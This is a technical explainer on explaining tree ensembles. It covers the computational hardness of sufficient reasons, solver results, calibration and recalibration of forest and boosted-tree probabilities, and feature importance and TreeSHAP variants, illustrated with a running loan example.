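A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Such problems are usually practical to solve.

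For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer is quick to verify once someone supplies the evidence. If a friend suggests two changes to get the loan approved, running the changed application through the forest shows whether they work, but finding the right changes may take a long search. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

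A "no" answer to a problem in coNP is quick to verify. A single counterexample proves that a set of values is not a sufficient reason, but a "yes" means that no counterexample exists. With 30 yes/no features left free, there are more than a billion completions to rule out.

Problems in Σ₂ᴾ combine the two kinds of search. A small sufficient reason is a small set of values for which no completion is a counterexample. Even a program that could check any proposed set instantly would still have to search through the possible sets. #P is the class of counting problems, which are at least as hard as deciding whether there is anything to count. Shapley values, a common kind of attribution, also become #P-hard to compute for ensembles when they explain the predicted class rather than the raw score.

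To prove hardness, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, convert logical formulas into forests. They start with a formula made of n alternatives, each a conjunction of conditions, such as "(steady job and low debt) or guarantor". They build one tree for each alternative, which votes yes when its conditions hold, and add n − 1 trees that always vote yes. If at least one alternative is true, at least n of the 2n − 1 trees vote yes, which is a majority. Otherwise, only the n − 1 constant trees vote yes, and the majority votes no. The forest therefore gives the same answer as the formula on every input. The lender's forest above is the case n = 2.

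The empty set is a sufficient reason for "yes" exactly when this forest votes yes for every possible input. Checking whether it does also settles whether the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. A fast way to check sufficient reasons in every forest would therefore solve every problem in coNP quickly.

Conversely, translating a forest into a formula can make the description far longer. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, proved that no translation of forests into such formulas keeps the formulas' size polynomial in the size of the forest. Suppose a forest has 21 trees, and each votes yes if a different feature is present. A person can describe this forest in one sentence: it predicts yes if at least 11 of the 21 features are present. Written as rules for "yes", it needs one rule for every set of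 11 features, or 352,716 rules.

### Smaller trees do not help, but fewer trees do

Bassan and colleagues show that all the questions in the table stay equally hard for ensembles even when the trees are kept shallow by limiting the size of each one to a constant. The construction above shows why this holds for the question about sufficient reasons. Deciding whether a formula is always true remains coNP-complete when each alternative has at most three conditions, and a tree that checks three conditions needs only four leaves. Trees with a single split are an exception for sufficient reasons, because each feature then contributes separately and one can pick the worst value for each free feature.

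Reducing the number of trees helps. A computer can list every combination of one leaf from each tree, discard those whose conditions contradict each other, and work out the decision for the rest. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations. For trees with 100 leaves each, that limit is a manageable one million with three trees, but 10²⁰ with ten and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with 500.

For a fixed number of trees, mᵏ is a polynomial in m, so most of the questions can be answered in polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous values takes only polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues also give evidence that no method can avoid an exponent that grows with the number of trees.

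They conclude that a few deep trees are better for explanation than many shallow ones. Using only a few trees would make a random forest less accurate. With a tree variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, going from 100 trees to three raises the variance of the average from 0.307 to 0.533. The result explains where the hardness comes from, but it is little help with forests large enough to predict well.

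### How far solvers get on real ensembles

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that some ensembles are hard to explain, but an ensemble trained on a real table may be much easier. Finding out requires running the best available programs on trained models.

Izza and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their formula describes the trees, fixes some of the applicant's values, and requires a different class to win the vote. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the fixed values are a sufficient reason. The method starts with all the applicant's values fixed and tries to free them one at a time. In the lender's example, it can free the steady job because the forest still always refuses. Freeing either the debt or the lack of a guarantor would allow an approval, so both stay fixed. A table with 20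 features needs only about 20 checks, although each could in principle take very long.

Boosted trees need a different solver because their leaves hold weights instead of votes. A MaxSAT solver finds the values that give the highest total weight, so it can find the largest lead another class could gain while the fixed features keep their values. If no other class can get ahead, the values of the fixed features are a sufficient reason.

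Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, instead convert the whole forest into a logical circuit. This takes longer at the start, but the circuit then makes it possible to list every sufficient reason for a decision. The studies reached these limits:

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izza and Marques-Silva | forests of 100 trees, depth 3–8, 32 data sets | one sufficient reason | average under 1 second on all but three data sets |
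| Ignatiev and colleagues | XGBoost, 50 trees per class, depth 3–4, 21 data sets | one sufficient reason | average 1.5 seconds, all 3,755 finished |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | the same | all the smallest changes | 428 of 3,755 unfinished after 5 minutes |
| Audemard and colleagues | forests of depth up to 8, 15 data sets | a smallest sufficient reason | 10 decisions on one data set finished within 10 minutes |
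| Ji and Darwiche | forests of 9–100 trees, depth up to 4, 19 data sets | circuits for listing all reasons | up to 53 minutes per class |

The first two rows are good evidence that ensembles can be explained exactly. Izza and Marques-Silva ran their experiments on an ordinary laptop, and explaining even a forest with 44,304 nodes took less than 7 seconds per decision. Their slowest cases came from data sets with many classes. On one with 64 features and 10 classes, the average was 2.8 seconds and the maximum 14.6. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports averages of a few seconds on most data sets for forests of 100 trees with depths up to 10. Its method also widens each value in a reason to the largest range that keeps the guarantee, so "income is 50" might become "income is between 42 and 61".

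Finding the smallest reason is much harder in practice than finding just one, as the theory suggests. Audemard and colleagues tried 250 decisions on each of their 15 data sets, so 10 successes is close to none. They propose another kind of reason, which must guarantee the decision in each of more than half of the trees. A program can check this quickly, one tree at a time. Such a reason may include unnecessary values, because it ignores cases where the trees that make up the majority change as the free features vary. In practice, these reasons were usually slightly shorter than the solver's, partly because the researchers tried removing values in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result.

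The successful tests all limited tree depth, so they don't show that solvers can handle 500 fully grown trees like those in Breiman's forests. Izza and Marques-Silva also changed scikit-learn's forests to count votes instead of averaging class proportions from the leaves, so their running times don't apply directly to the forests that most scikit-learn users train.

### What computational hardness leaves out

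Bassan and colleagues distinguish their computational notion of interpretability from whether people understand a model. The two can differ. A computer can quickly check a sufficient reason in a tree with 10,000 leaves, but nobody can understand the whole tree. Counting completions takes polynomial time for a single tree but is #P-complete for a single linear model, even though people usually consider both kinds readable.

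A path through a tree can also contain more tests than are needed to explain the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that even decision trees designed to be interpretable need explanations. In the loan tree, applicant D reaches a leaf through two tests, "debt ratio above 0.36" and "income above 35". If the lender resolves that leaf's tie as "repaid", the debt ratio doesn't affect D's predicted class, because applicants with low debt are also predicted to repay. D's income alone is then a sufficient reason for the prediction.

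A decision can also have many sufficient reasons. On a data set of radar signals with 34 features, Ji and Darwiche found an average of 761 sufficient reasons per decision, in a forest with only 16 trees and 270 nodes. The average on the small iris data set was one. All the sufficient reasons for a decision are correct, and there is no logical basis for showing a person one rather than another. It was easier to describe how to reverse a decision, which on every data set took changes to fewer than two features on average.

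The reasons can also be too long to keep in mind easily. Those that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for XGBoost contained nine features on average. A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values of the features it leaves out, even impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so some of its features may be there only to cover cases that can't occur. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers can exclude impossible combinations, but someone has to specify the restrictions first.

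A sufficient reason also guarantees only the predicted class, as the definition in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) states. D's income guarantees the class "repaid", but the predicted probability of repayment can still be 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the debt ratio.

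## Can the predicted probabilities be taken at face value?

A lender who sets interest rates by risk needs predicted probabilities that match actual repayment rates. About 70% of the applicants with a predicted repayment probability of 0.7 should repay. Tree ensembles don't guarantee this. Random forests often come fairly close, while boosted trees vary between libraries. Both can be badly wrong when the outcome is rare, and the way a forest is built makes its probabilities for its own training rows almost inevitably misleading.

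### Right on average or right for each case

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability p of belonging to a class, a share p belongs to that class. Shaker and Hüllermeier contrast this with the stricter requirement that the prediction for each case equal that case's true probability. Suppose two leaves of a tree contain equally many loan applicants and both predict a repayment probability of 0.25, but 10% of applicants in the first leaf repay and 40% in the second. The tree is calibrated because 25% of the applicants in the two leaves together repay, but its prediction is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

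Nobody can check the stricter requirement on real data, because we see only whether an applicant repays, not the true probability of repayment. The usual definition is easier to check, but a useless model can satisfy it. If 60% of future applicants repay, a model that predicts 0.6 for all of them is calibrated but doesn't separate good risks from bad ones. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) included such a model among 21 classifiers tested on 30 two-class data sets, and the constant model ranked first on one measure of calibration error. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) ranked the same classifiers by AUC, and the constant model came last.

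### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Suppose a model predicts a repayment probability of 0.9 for each of 100 loans, and 80 are repaid. It predicts 0.3 for each of another 100, and 30 are repaid. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

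The result depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose one bin runs from 0.8 to 1. It holds 50 loans with a prediction of 0.82, of which 46 are repaid, and 50 with a prediction of 0.98, of which 44 are repaid. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error, although each prediction is off by 0.10. Small bins can show an error where there is none. If the true probability is 0.5 and the model predicts exactly that, the observed frequency in a bin of ten cases will still differ from the prediction by about 0.12 on average, by chance.

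The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with other things. Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated data with known probabilities, and even the true probabilities had a Brier score above 0.23. Most of them were close to 0.5, so the outcomes were largely random. (They count only one class, so always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. Shaker and Hüllermeier add up both classes, which doubles the score.)

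### Calibration and tree depth

Shaker and Hüllermeier divide the expected Brier score into three parts. Calibration loss measures the gap between each prediction and the average true probability of the cases that receive it. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities differ among those cases. The rest is irreducible loss, which remains because the outcomes are partly random.

The numbers in the toy problem are consistent with eight equally likely cases whose true probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One split separates the first four cases from the last four. In the left group, 80% of the training examples are positive, so the tree predicts 0.8, but the true average is 0.75. With two classes, the calibration loss is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The four true probabilities differ from their average by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The mean squared difference is 0.0125,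 so the grouping loss is 2 × 0.0125 = 0.025. The right group is a mirror image, so the whole tree has the same losses.

| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Split until pure | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(The paper's text swaps the averages of the two groups and prints 0.29 in place of 0.28, but the values here are the ones that add up to its totals.)

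The unsplit tree, like the constant model, is perfectly calibrated but has the largest grouping loss. Deeper trees usually have a lower grouping loss, but they estimate each probability from fewer rows. The pure tree has a high grouping loss because it can predict only 0 or 1, which sorts the cases into two groups. Its estimates are also unreliable, since a misleading training example can give a case with a true probability of 0.1 a prediction of 1.

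Forests have the same trade-off. In a simulation with two features, Shaker and Hüllermeier got better calibration with a maximum depth of 4 than with 2 or 8. Increasing the number of trees from 5 to 50, and again to 500, also brought the predictions closer to the true probabilities.

### How each kind of ensemble distorts probabilities

Averaging tends to keep a forest's predictions away from 0 and 1. A forest predicts 0 only if every tree does, so when the true probability is 0, any tree's error raises the average. If 5% of the trees wrongly predict 1 and the rest predict 0, the forest predicts 0.05. The effect is stronger when the trees differ more, as they do when each split considers fewer features. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford simulated data with ten features. Predictions ranged from 0.012 to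 0.984 for a forest that considered all ten features at each split, and from 0.030 to 0.952 for one that considered two.

Forests can also predict probabilities that are too extreme. Shaker and Hüllermeier simulated two classes that overlapped heavily, so that most true probabilities were near 0.5. With only a few features, default forests predicted values too close to 0 and 1, because fully grown trees fit the noise in the labels and were too similar for averaging to remove it. More features made the trees more diverse and the predictions less extreme.

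Boosted trees have a reputation for pulling probabilities toward the middle in the same way, which goes back to a 2005 paper by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. They studied AdaBoost, whose trees cast weighted votes. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost instead fit log-odds scores by minimizing log-loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, so the 2005 finding doesn't directly apply to them. Their probabilities depend more on when training stops. Predictions are still close to the starting value after too few rounds and become too extreme after too many, as in Friedman's simulation, where log-loss got worse while the error rate was still falling.

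Calibration also differs among the gradient-boosting libraries. Manokhin measured it with Spiegelhalter's Z, the number of standard errors between the Brier score and the value it should have if the predicted probabilities were right. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction count as significant miscalibration. XGBoost was significantly miscalibrated in 96.7% of the 150 test sets, LightGBM in 80.7% and CatBoost in 40%. The average distance from zero was 8.7 for XGBoost, 1.9 for CatBoost and just above 1.96 for random forests. The test can miss errors that cancel out, and a large test set can make a small distortion significant. All three libraries normally minimize log-loss for two classes, so the loss function doesn't explain the differences between them. Manokhin did not test whether the number of boosting rounds explains them.

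XGBoost's probabilities also compare poorly with those of foundation models. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 foundation models on 160 classification data sets, with at most 5,000 training rows each. All 11 ranked ahead of XGBoost on the Brier score, and ten did on ECE. Across all the models, calibration was worse on data sets where neighboring rows often had different labels.

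### Why the training rows mislead

Fully grown trees repeat the labels of the rows they trained on, and about 63.2% of a forest's trees trained on any given row. If the row's out-of-bag probability is s, and y is 1 for a positive row and 0 for a negative one, the whole forest predicts about

0.632y + 0.368s

Suppose two training rows both have an out-of-bag probability of 0.4, the average from the trees that weren't trained on them. If the first row is positive and the second is negative, the full forest gives them probabilities of 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.4 = 0.78 and 0.368 × 0.4 = 0.15. The difference of 0.63 comes entirely from their labels.

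By this formula, every positive training row gets a predicted probability of at least 0.63 and every negative row at most 0.37. The forest therefore has an AUC of 1 on its training rows even if the labels are random. Larger leaves weaken the effect but don't remove it. The same bias affects rules fitted to these probabilities.

Recalibrating on the training rows would make the probabilities worse. All the training rows with a prediction above 0.63 are positive, so the correction would turn a new applicant's 0.7 into something close to 1. Shaker and Hüllermeier list a separate calibration set, cross-validation and out-of-bag predictions as sound alternatives. They cite a 2019 comparison by Johansson and colleagues in which out-of-bag predictions generally worked better than a separate set, probably because the forest could then train on all the rows. Boosted trees usually train on every row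 in every round, so they have no out-of-bag predictions and need one of the other two methods.

### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration leaves the trained model alone and learns a function that turns its predictions into better probabilities.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic function with two parameters. When applied to log-odds, it multiplies them by a number a and adds a number b, choosing both to minimize log-loss on the calibration data. If a model is overconfident, the best values might be a = 0.5 and b = 0. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so a prediction of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1). A prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and 0.5 stays the same. Some software, including scikit-learn, can apply the formula to the probabilities instead. That version can't leave a calibrated model's predictions unchanged, because no logistic function of p equals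 p everywhere.

**Beta calibration** adds a third parameter to correct high and low predictions differently. The corrected odds are eᶜ × pᵃ / (1 − p)ᵇ. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a prediction of 0.9 falls to 0.74, while 0.1 barely changes, to 0.095. With a = b, it is the same as Platt scaling on the log-odds.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher prediction should never lead to a lower corrected probability. It starts from the outcomes in order of their predictions and averages neighbors wherever the order is wrong. For eight held-out loans, where 1 means repaid, it gives these results:

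| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The loans at 0.3 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7, so each pair gets its average, 0.5. The method can fit a distortion of any increasing shape, but here it gives the loans at 0.3 and 0.7 the same probability and assigns four others a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If one such extreme prediction is wrong on new data, the log-loss is infinite.

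**Venn-Abers calibration** softens such certainties by running isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with its outcome set to 0 and once with it set to 1. For a new loan with a prediction of 0.85, the first run gives 0.5, because it averages the added 0 with the 1 from the repaid loan at 0.8. The second gives 1. The gap between these values, p₀ and p₁, shows how little data there is near 0.85. A common way to combine them is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 1/1.5 = 0.67.

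With more than two classes, one can correct each class's probability separately and rescale the results to add up to 1, or correct all of them together. Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by the same number. Matrix scaling lets the score for each class affect all the others, which takes 110 parameters for ten classes and easily overfits a small calibration set. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) adds penalties that grow stronger as the calibration set gets smaller, so that the method falls back on a simpler correction.

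Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, say that temperature scaling can't be used on forests that count votes, because such forests have no log-odds. Berta and colleagues apply it by taking logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a floor of about −90 in place of the logarithm of zero. A class with no votes still has a probability near zero after ordinary temperature scaling.

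### When recalibration helps

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared seven recalibration methods with three plain forests on 30 two-class data sets. One forest had default settings, one was tuned, and one had five times as many trees. On the Brier score, all three plain forests and two methods designed for trees were in the top group, whose members did not differ significantly. One of these methods keeps small leaves from making predictions, and the other moves each forest prediction part of the way toward certainty. On expected calibration error (ECE), the tuned forest was again in the top group, together with Venn-Abers. No recalibration method consistently improved on a well-tuned forest.

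Recalibration looks much more useful in BeyondArena. *Beyond IID* reports that recalibration improved the multiclass log-loss of nine of the 11 models, including all the tree ensembles. The exceptions were TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP. The paper recommends recalibrating the other models by default.

These results differ partly because the studies had different designs. Shaker and Hüllermeier tested only forests on two-class problems, and they set aside a tenth of the data when a method needed a calibration set. BeyondArena tested other kinds of models and more classes, and it used saved predictions, so the models lost no training rows.

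The number of classes seems by itself to affect how much recalibration helps. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set, measuring the change in the Brier score. A correction that uses only the model's predictions can't add information about the cases, so any real improvement must come from better calibration. For eight classical model types, five of them tree ensembles, the best methods on two-class data beat about 60% of their competitors, and leaving the predictions alone beat about 50%. With more classes, structured matrix scaling beat nearly 70%, and leaving the predictions alone beat fewer than half. The two-class models had been tuned for AUC, which doesn't measure calibration, and the multiclass models for log-loss, so if anything the two-class models should have had more room for improvement.

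How much a calibration method appears to help also depends on the score. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that, averaged over 21 classifiers, Venn-Abers lowered log-loss by 14% but the Brier score by only 4%. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by almost as much but slightly raised log-loss, as expected of a method that produces probabilities of exactly zero and one. ECE can be misleading, since methods in CalArena that sort predictions into bins did well on it but often worsened the Brier score.

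Averages over many models also hide large differences between them. In Manokhin's results, Venn-Abers lowered XGBoost's log-loss by 11–13% and LightGBM's by about 6%, but raised CatBoost's by 2%. Part of CatBoost's increase may come from training on fewer rows, since the calibration set was taken from the training data.

For a two-class forest, it makes sense to start by tuning the depth or leaf size and adding trees. The tuning should use log-loss or the Brier score, because Fernandes Machado and colleagues warn that tuning a forest for AUC can worsen its calibration. Recalibration is more promising for XGBoost, LightGBM and problems with many classes, provided that it lowers either score on data not used to build the model or the recalibration.

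### Rare outcomes and undersampling

When one class is very rare, analysts often train on all of its cases and only a sample of the others. This undersampling saves time, but it makes the rare class look more common than it is. If the sample keeps a share β of the common class, the odds of the rare class are 1/β times too high. The standard correction multiplies them by β, which turns a prediction s into

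βs / (βs − s + 1)

With β = 0.03, a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.029.

Phelps and colleagues found that this formula works poorly for random forests. They applied it to the two forests described above, which considered ten and two features per split and were trained on data undersampled at this rate. Before the correction, the forests' average predictions were almost identical, and their highest predictions were 0.984 and 0.952, or odds of about 61 to 1 and 20 to 1. The formula multiplies these odds by 0.03, giving 1.85 and 0.60, so the highest predictions fell to 0.649 and 0.373. The average predictions now differed by 4.9%. The formula is correct if the model's probabilities are right for the undersampled data, but it greatly magnifies small errors near 1.

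The same thing happened with real data on wildfires in part of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training rows contained a fire. The corrected forests' predictions for the total number of fires varied by more than 40% depending on the sampling rate and the number of features per split, although neither setting should affect the expected number of fires.

Part of the error may come from the trees themselves. In simulations without any undersampling, Phelps and colleagues found that fully grown trees predicted the rare class up to 23% too often, although many researchers believe that trees neglect it. The bias was at most about 4% when the features had bell-shaped (normal) distributions, but again reached 23% with skewed (lognormal) ones. The wildfire results did not always fit this pattern, so the direction of the bias in a new data set is hard to guess.

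Phelps and colleagues recommend methods that learn the correction from data, such as beta calibration, though they did not test them on these forests. The calibration data must contain the classes in their natural proportions, so calibrating probabilities for rare outcomes requires a lot of data. At the wildfire data's rate of 0.06%, a calibration set of 10,000 rows would contain about six fires.

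## How do attribution methods and counterfactuals use the model's score?

Attribution methods divide a model's output for one case among the features. Counterfactuals describe a change to the case that would move the output across a threshold. The results of both can depend on whether the output is a log-odds score, a probability or a class. Feature importance, an older and simpler measure, summarizes the whole model instead of one prediction.

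### Importance over the whole model

Impurity importance adds up how much a feature's splits reduce impurity, weighting each split by the share of rows that reach it. In the loan tree, the first split, on debt ratio, lowers the Gini impurity from 0.48 to 0.16 and contributes 0.32. The split on income lowers it from 0.32 to 0.20, but only half of the rows reach that split, so it contributes 0.06. Debt ratio therefore gets 84% of the total importance, although income was almost as good a choice for the first split.

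Impurity importance favors features that offer many places to split. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated tables of 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the outcome, yet forests gave the continuous feature and those with many categories much more importance than the rest. A feature with two categories allows only one split, one with four allows seven, and one with 20 allows 524,287. The more splits a feature allows, the more likely it is that at least one will seem to separate the outcomes well by chance. When they made the two-category feature informative, with 30% positive cases in one category and 70% in the other, its impurity importance barely rose.

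Nembrini, König and Wright corrected this bias in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018) with a method almost as fast as the standard one.

Permutation importance instead shuffles the values in one column and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. In Strobl's simulation, it averaged about zero for useless features, but it varied more from run to run for features with many categories, so a useless feature could easily come first in a single run. When 40% of cases were positive in one of the informative feature's categories and 60% in the other, that feature ranked first in only 41% of runs. This rose to 73% with trees that choose features by a statistical test and are grown on samples drawn without replacement.

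Shuffling can also make a feature look important only because it is correlated with another. Suppose repayment depends on income but not on education, and people with more education tend to earn more. Some trees will split on education as a substitute for income, so shuffling education makes their predictions worse and education looks important. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes a conditional version, which in this example would shuffle education only among people with similar incomes to measure what education adds once income is known.

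Which version is better depends on the purpose. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* gives the example of genetic studies, where a marker may have no effect of its own but still help locate a nearby variant that does.

Impurity importance can also fall when a feature's effect grows, even without chance patterns or correlations. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a model that gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the tree tests fever first, fever reduces the variance by 400 and cough by 800. A second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so its tree tests cough first. Fever's importance then rises to 800 and cough's falls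 to 625, even though cough now has a larger effect on the score.

### The Shapley value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the output one would expect if only the features in the set S were known. The features become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when its turn comes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

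φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S of features other than i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the M features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Take a new applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.40. The loan tree gives a repayment probability of 0, while its average over the ten training loans is 0.6. The tree never tests age or region, so only two features need attention. If a feature is unknown, suppose that the applicant goes down both branches in proportion to the training rows. The expected probabilities are then

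- v(nothing known) = 0.6
- v(debt ratio) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- v(income) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- v(both) = 0

If debt ratio comes first, it changes the output by 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it comes second, the change is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.45. For income, the changes are −0.1 and −0.2, so its value is −0.15. The two values add up to −0.6, the full change in the output from 0.6 to 0.

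Lundberg and colleagues call such values SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. For a given v, they are the only attributions with three properties: they add up to the output minus its average, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and a feature's attribution can't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. A patient with both symptoms gets 30 points for each in the first fever model, and 30 for fever and 35 for cough in the second.

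A single number per feature hides interactions. In the loan example, revealing only the debt ratio lowers the output by 0.4 and revealing only income lowers it by 0.1, but revealing both lowers it by 0.6. The extra drop of 0.1 is an interaction, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two features. SHAP interaction values report it separately.

### TreeSHAP, leaf by leaf

Calculating v for every set of features quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features have over a million subsets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes the TreeSHAP algorithm, which gets the same result in one pass through each tree.

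As it descends a tree, TreeSHAP stores two numbers for each feature on the path. One is the share of applicants, estimated from the training rows, who continue along the path if the feature is unknown. The other is 1 if this applicant's value fits the path and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm also tracks how many feature sets of each size reach the current node, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. If a feature appears twice on a path, the algorithm undoes its first entry and adds a combined one.

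At each leaf, a feature's contribution is the difference between its two numbers, times the average share that the other features on the path let through, times the leaf's value. The loan tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Value | Debt ratio's contribution | Income's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio ≤ 0.36 | 1.0 | (0 − 0.5) × 1 × 1.0 = −0.50 | 0 |
| Debt ratio > 0.36, income ≤ 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
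| Debt ratio > 0.36, income > 35 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | (0 − 0.4) × 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.15 |
| Total | | −0.45 | −0.15 |

The third leaf's condition on income lets through 0.4 of applicants when income is unknown and none when it is known. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so debt ratio's middle factor is the average, 0.2. The condition on debt ratio lets through 0.5 of applicants when debt ratio is unknown and all of them when it is known, so income's middle factor is 0.75.

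A feature's attribution value for an ensemble is the sum of its values for the individual trees. With T trees of at most L leaves and depth D, the running time is proportional to TLD². For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, this is about 1.2 million steps, compared with about 670 billion for going through every subset of 20 features. In the 2018 experiments, explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees, a depth of 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

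### Different ways to leave a feature out

The calculation above is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which fills in unknown features using the row counts stored in the tree. The interventional version fills them in from a background data set. To find v(debt ratio), it sets every background applicant's debt ratio to 0.40, keeps their other features unchanged and averages the predictions. With the ten loans as background, three applicants have incomes of at most 35 and get a prediction of 0, while the other seven get 0.5, so v(debt ratio) is 0.35 instead of 0.2.

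For one background row, the algorithm mixes that row's values with the applicant's. A mixture reaches a given leaf only if it takes the applicant's value for certain features and the background row's value for certain others. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that this condition lets the algorithm avoid going through every subset of features. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of trees, leaves and background rows.

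A third possibility is the true conditional average, which uses only applicants who resemble this one on the known features. All three loans with incomes of at most 35 also have debt ratios above 0.36, so someone with a low income would be expected to get a prediction of 0, not 0.5. If we count applicants on the same side of the tree's thresholds as similar, the three approaches give these results:

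| Version | v(debt ratio) | v(income) | Debt ratio's attribution | Income's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Interventional | 0.35 | 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.225 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

All three explain the same prediction of the same tree, but they differ in which feature they rank higher. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the path-dependent and interventional versions differ whenever features are correlated.

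Path-dependent values also depend on the order in which a tree tests features. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) constructs two trees that have the same leaves and predictions but test two correlated features in opposite orders. For one case, the path-dependent attribution of the first feature is 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, a difference that more data would not remove. The interventional attribution is 1.5 in both trees.

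Researchers disagree about which version to use. Liu and colleagues prefer the interventional one, because an explanation of a model's behavior should not depend on how its trees are arranged. Li, Yu and Low (2026) use the path-dependent one in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, arguing that mixing values from different rows creates unrealistic cases, which can make explanations open to manipulation. Someone auditing what a model computes has good reason to choose the interventional version, since it gives identical explanations for models with identical predictions. But the SHAP values built into XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent, so many published ones are too.

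### Log-odds, probability or class

Boosted trees add up log-odds, and TreeSHAP normally explains that sum. An attribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but raises a probability of 0.953 only to 0.982.

Log-odds attributions can't be converted into probabilities separately. Suppose a model starts at a log-odds score of 0 and two features each add 2. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both. Converting each attribution separately gives two rises of 0.38, or 0.76 in total, but the actual rise is 0.48. Each feature's Shapley value on the probability scale is 0.24. The two features interact on that scale, although they don't in log-odds.

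Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose an applicant has a log-odds score of 3 and is compared with four background applicants. Three differ from the applicant only in income, which lowers their scores by 2, and one differs only in debt ratio, which lowers the score by 5. Averaged over the four, the attributions in log-odds are 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 for income and 5/4 = 1.25 for debt ratio. In probabilities, they are 0.17 for income and 0.21 for debt ratio. Debt ratio ranks higher in probabilities because its single large drop in score lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.12.

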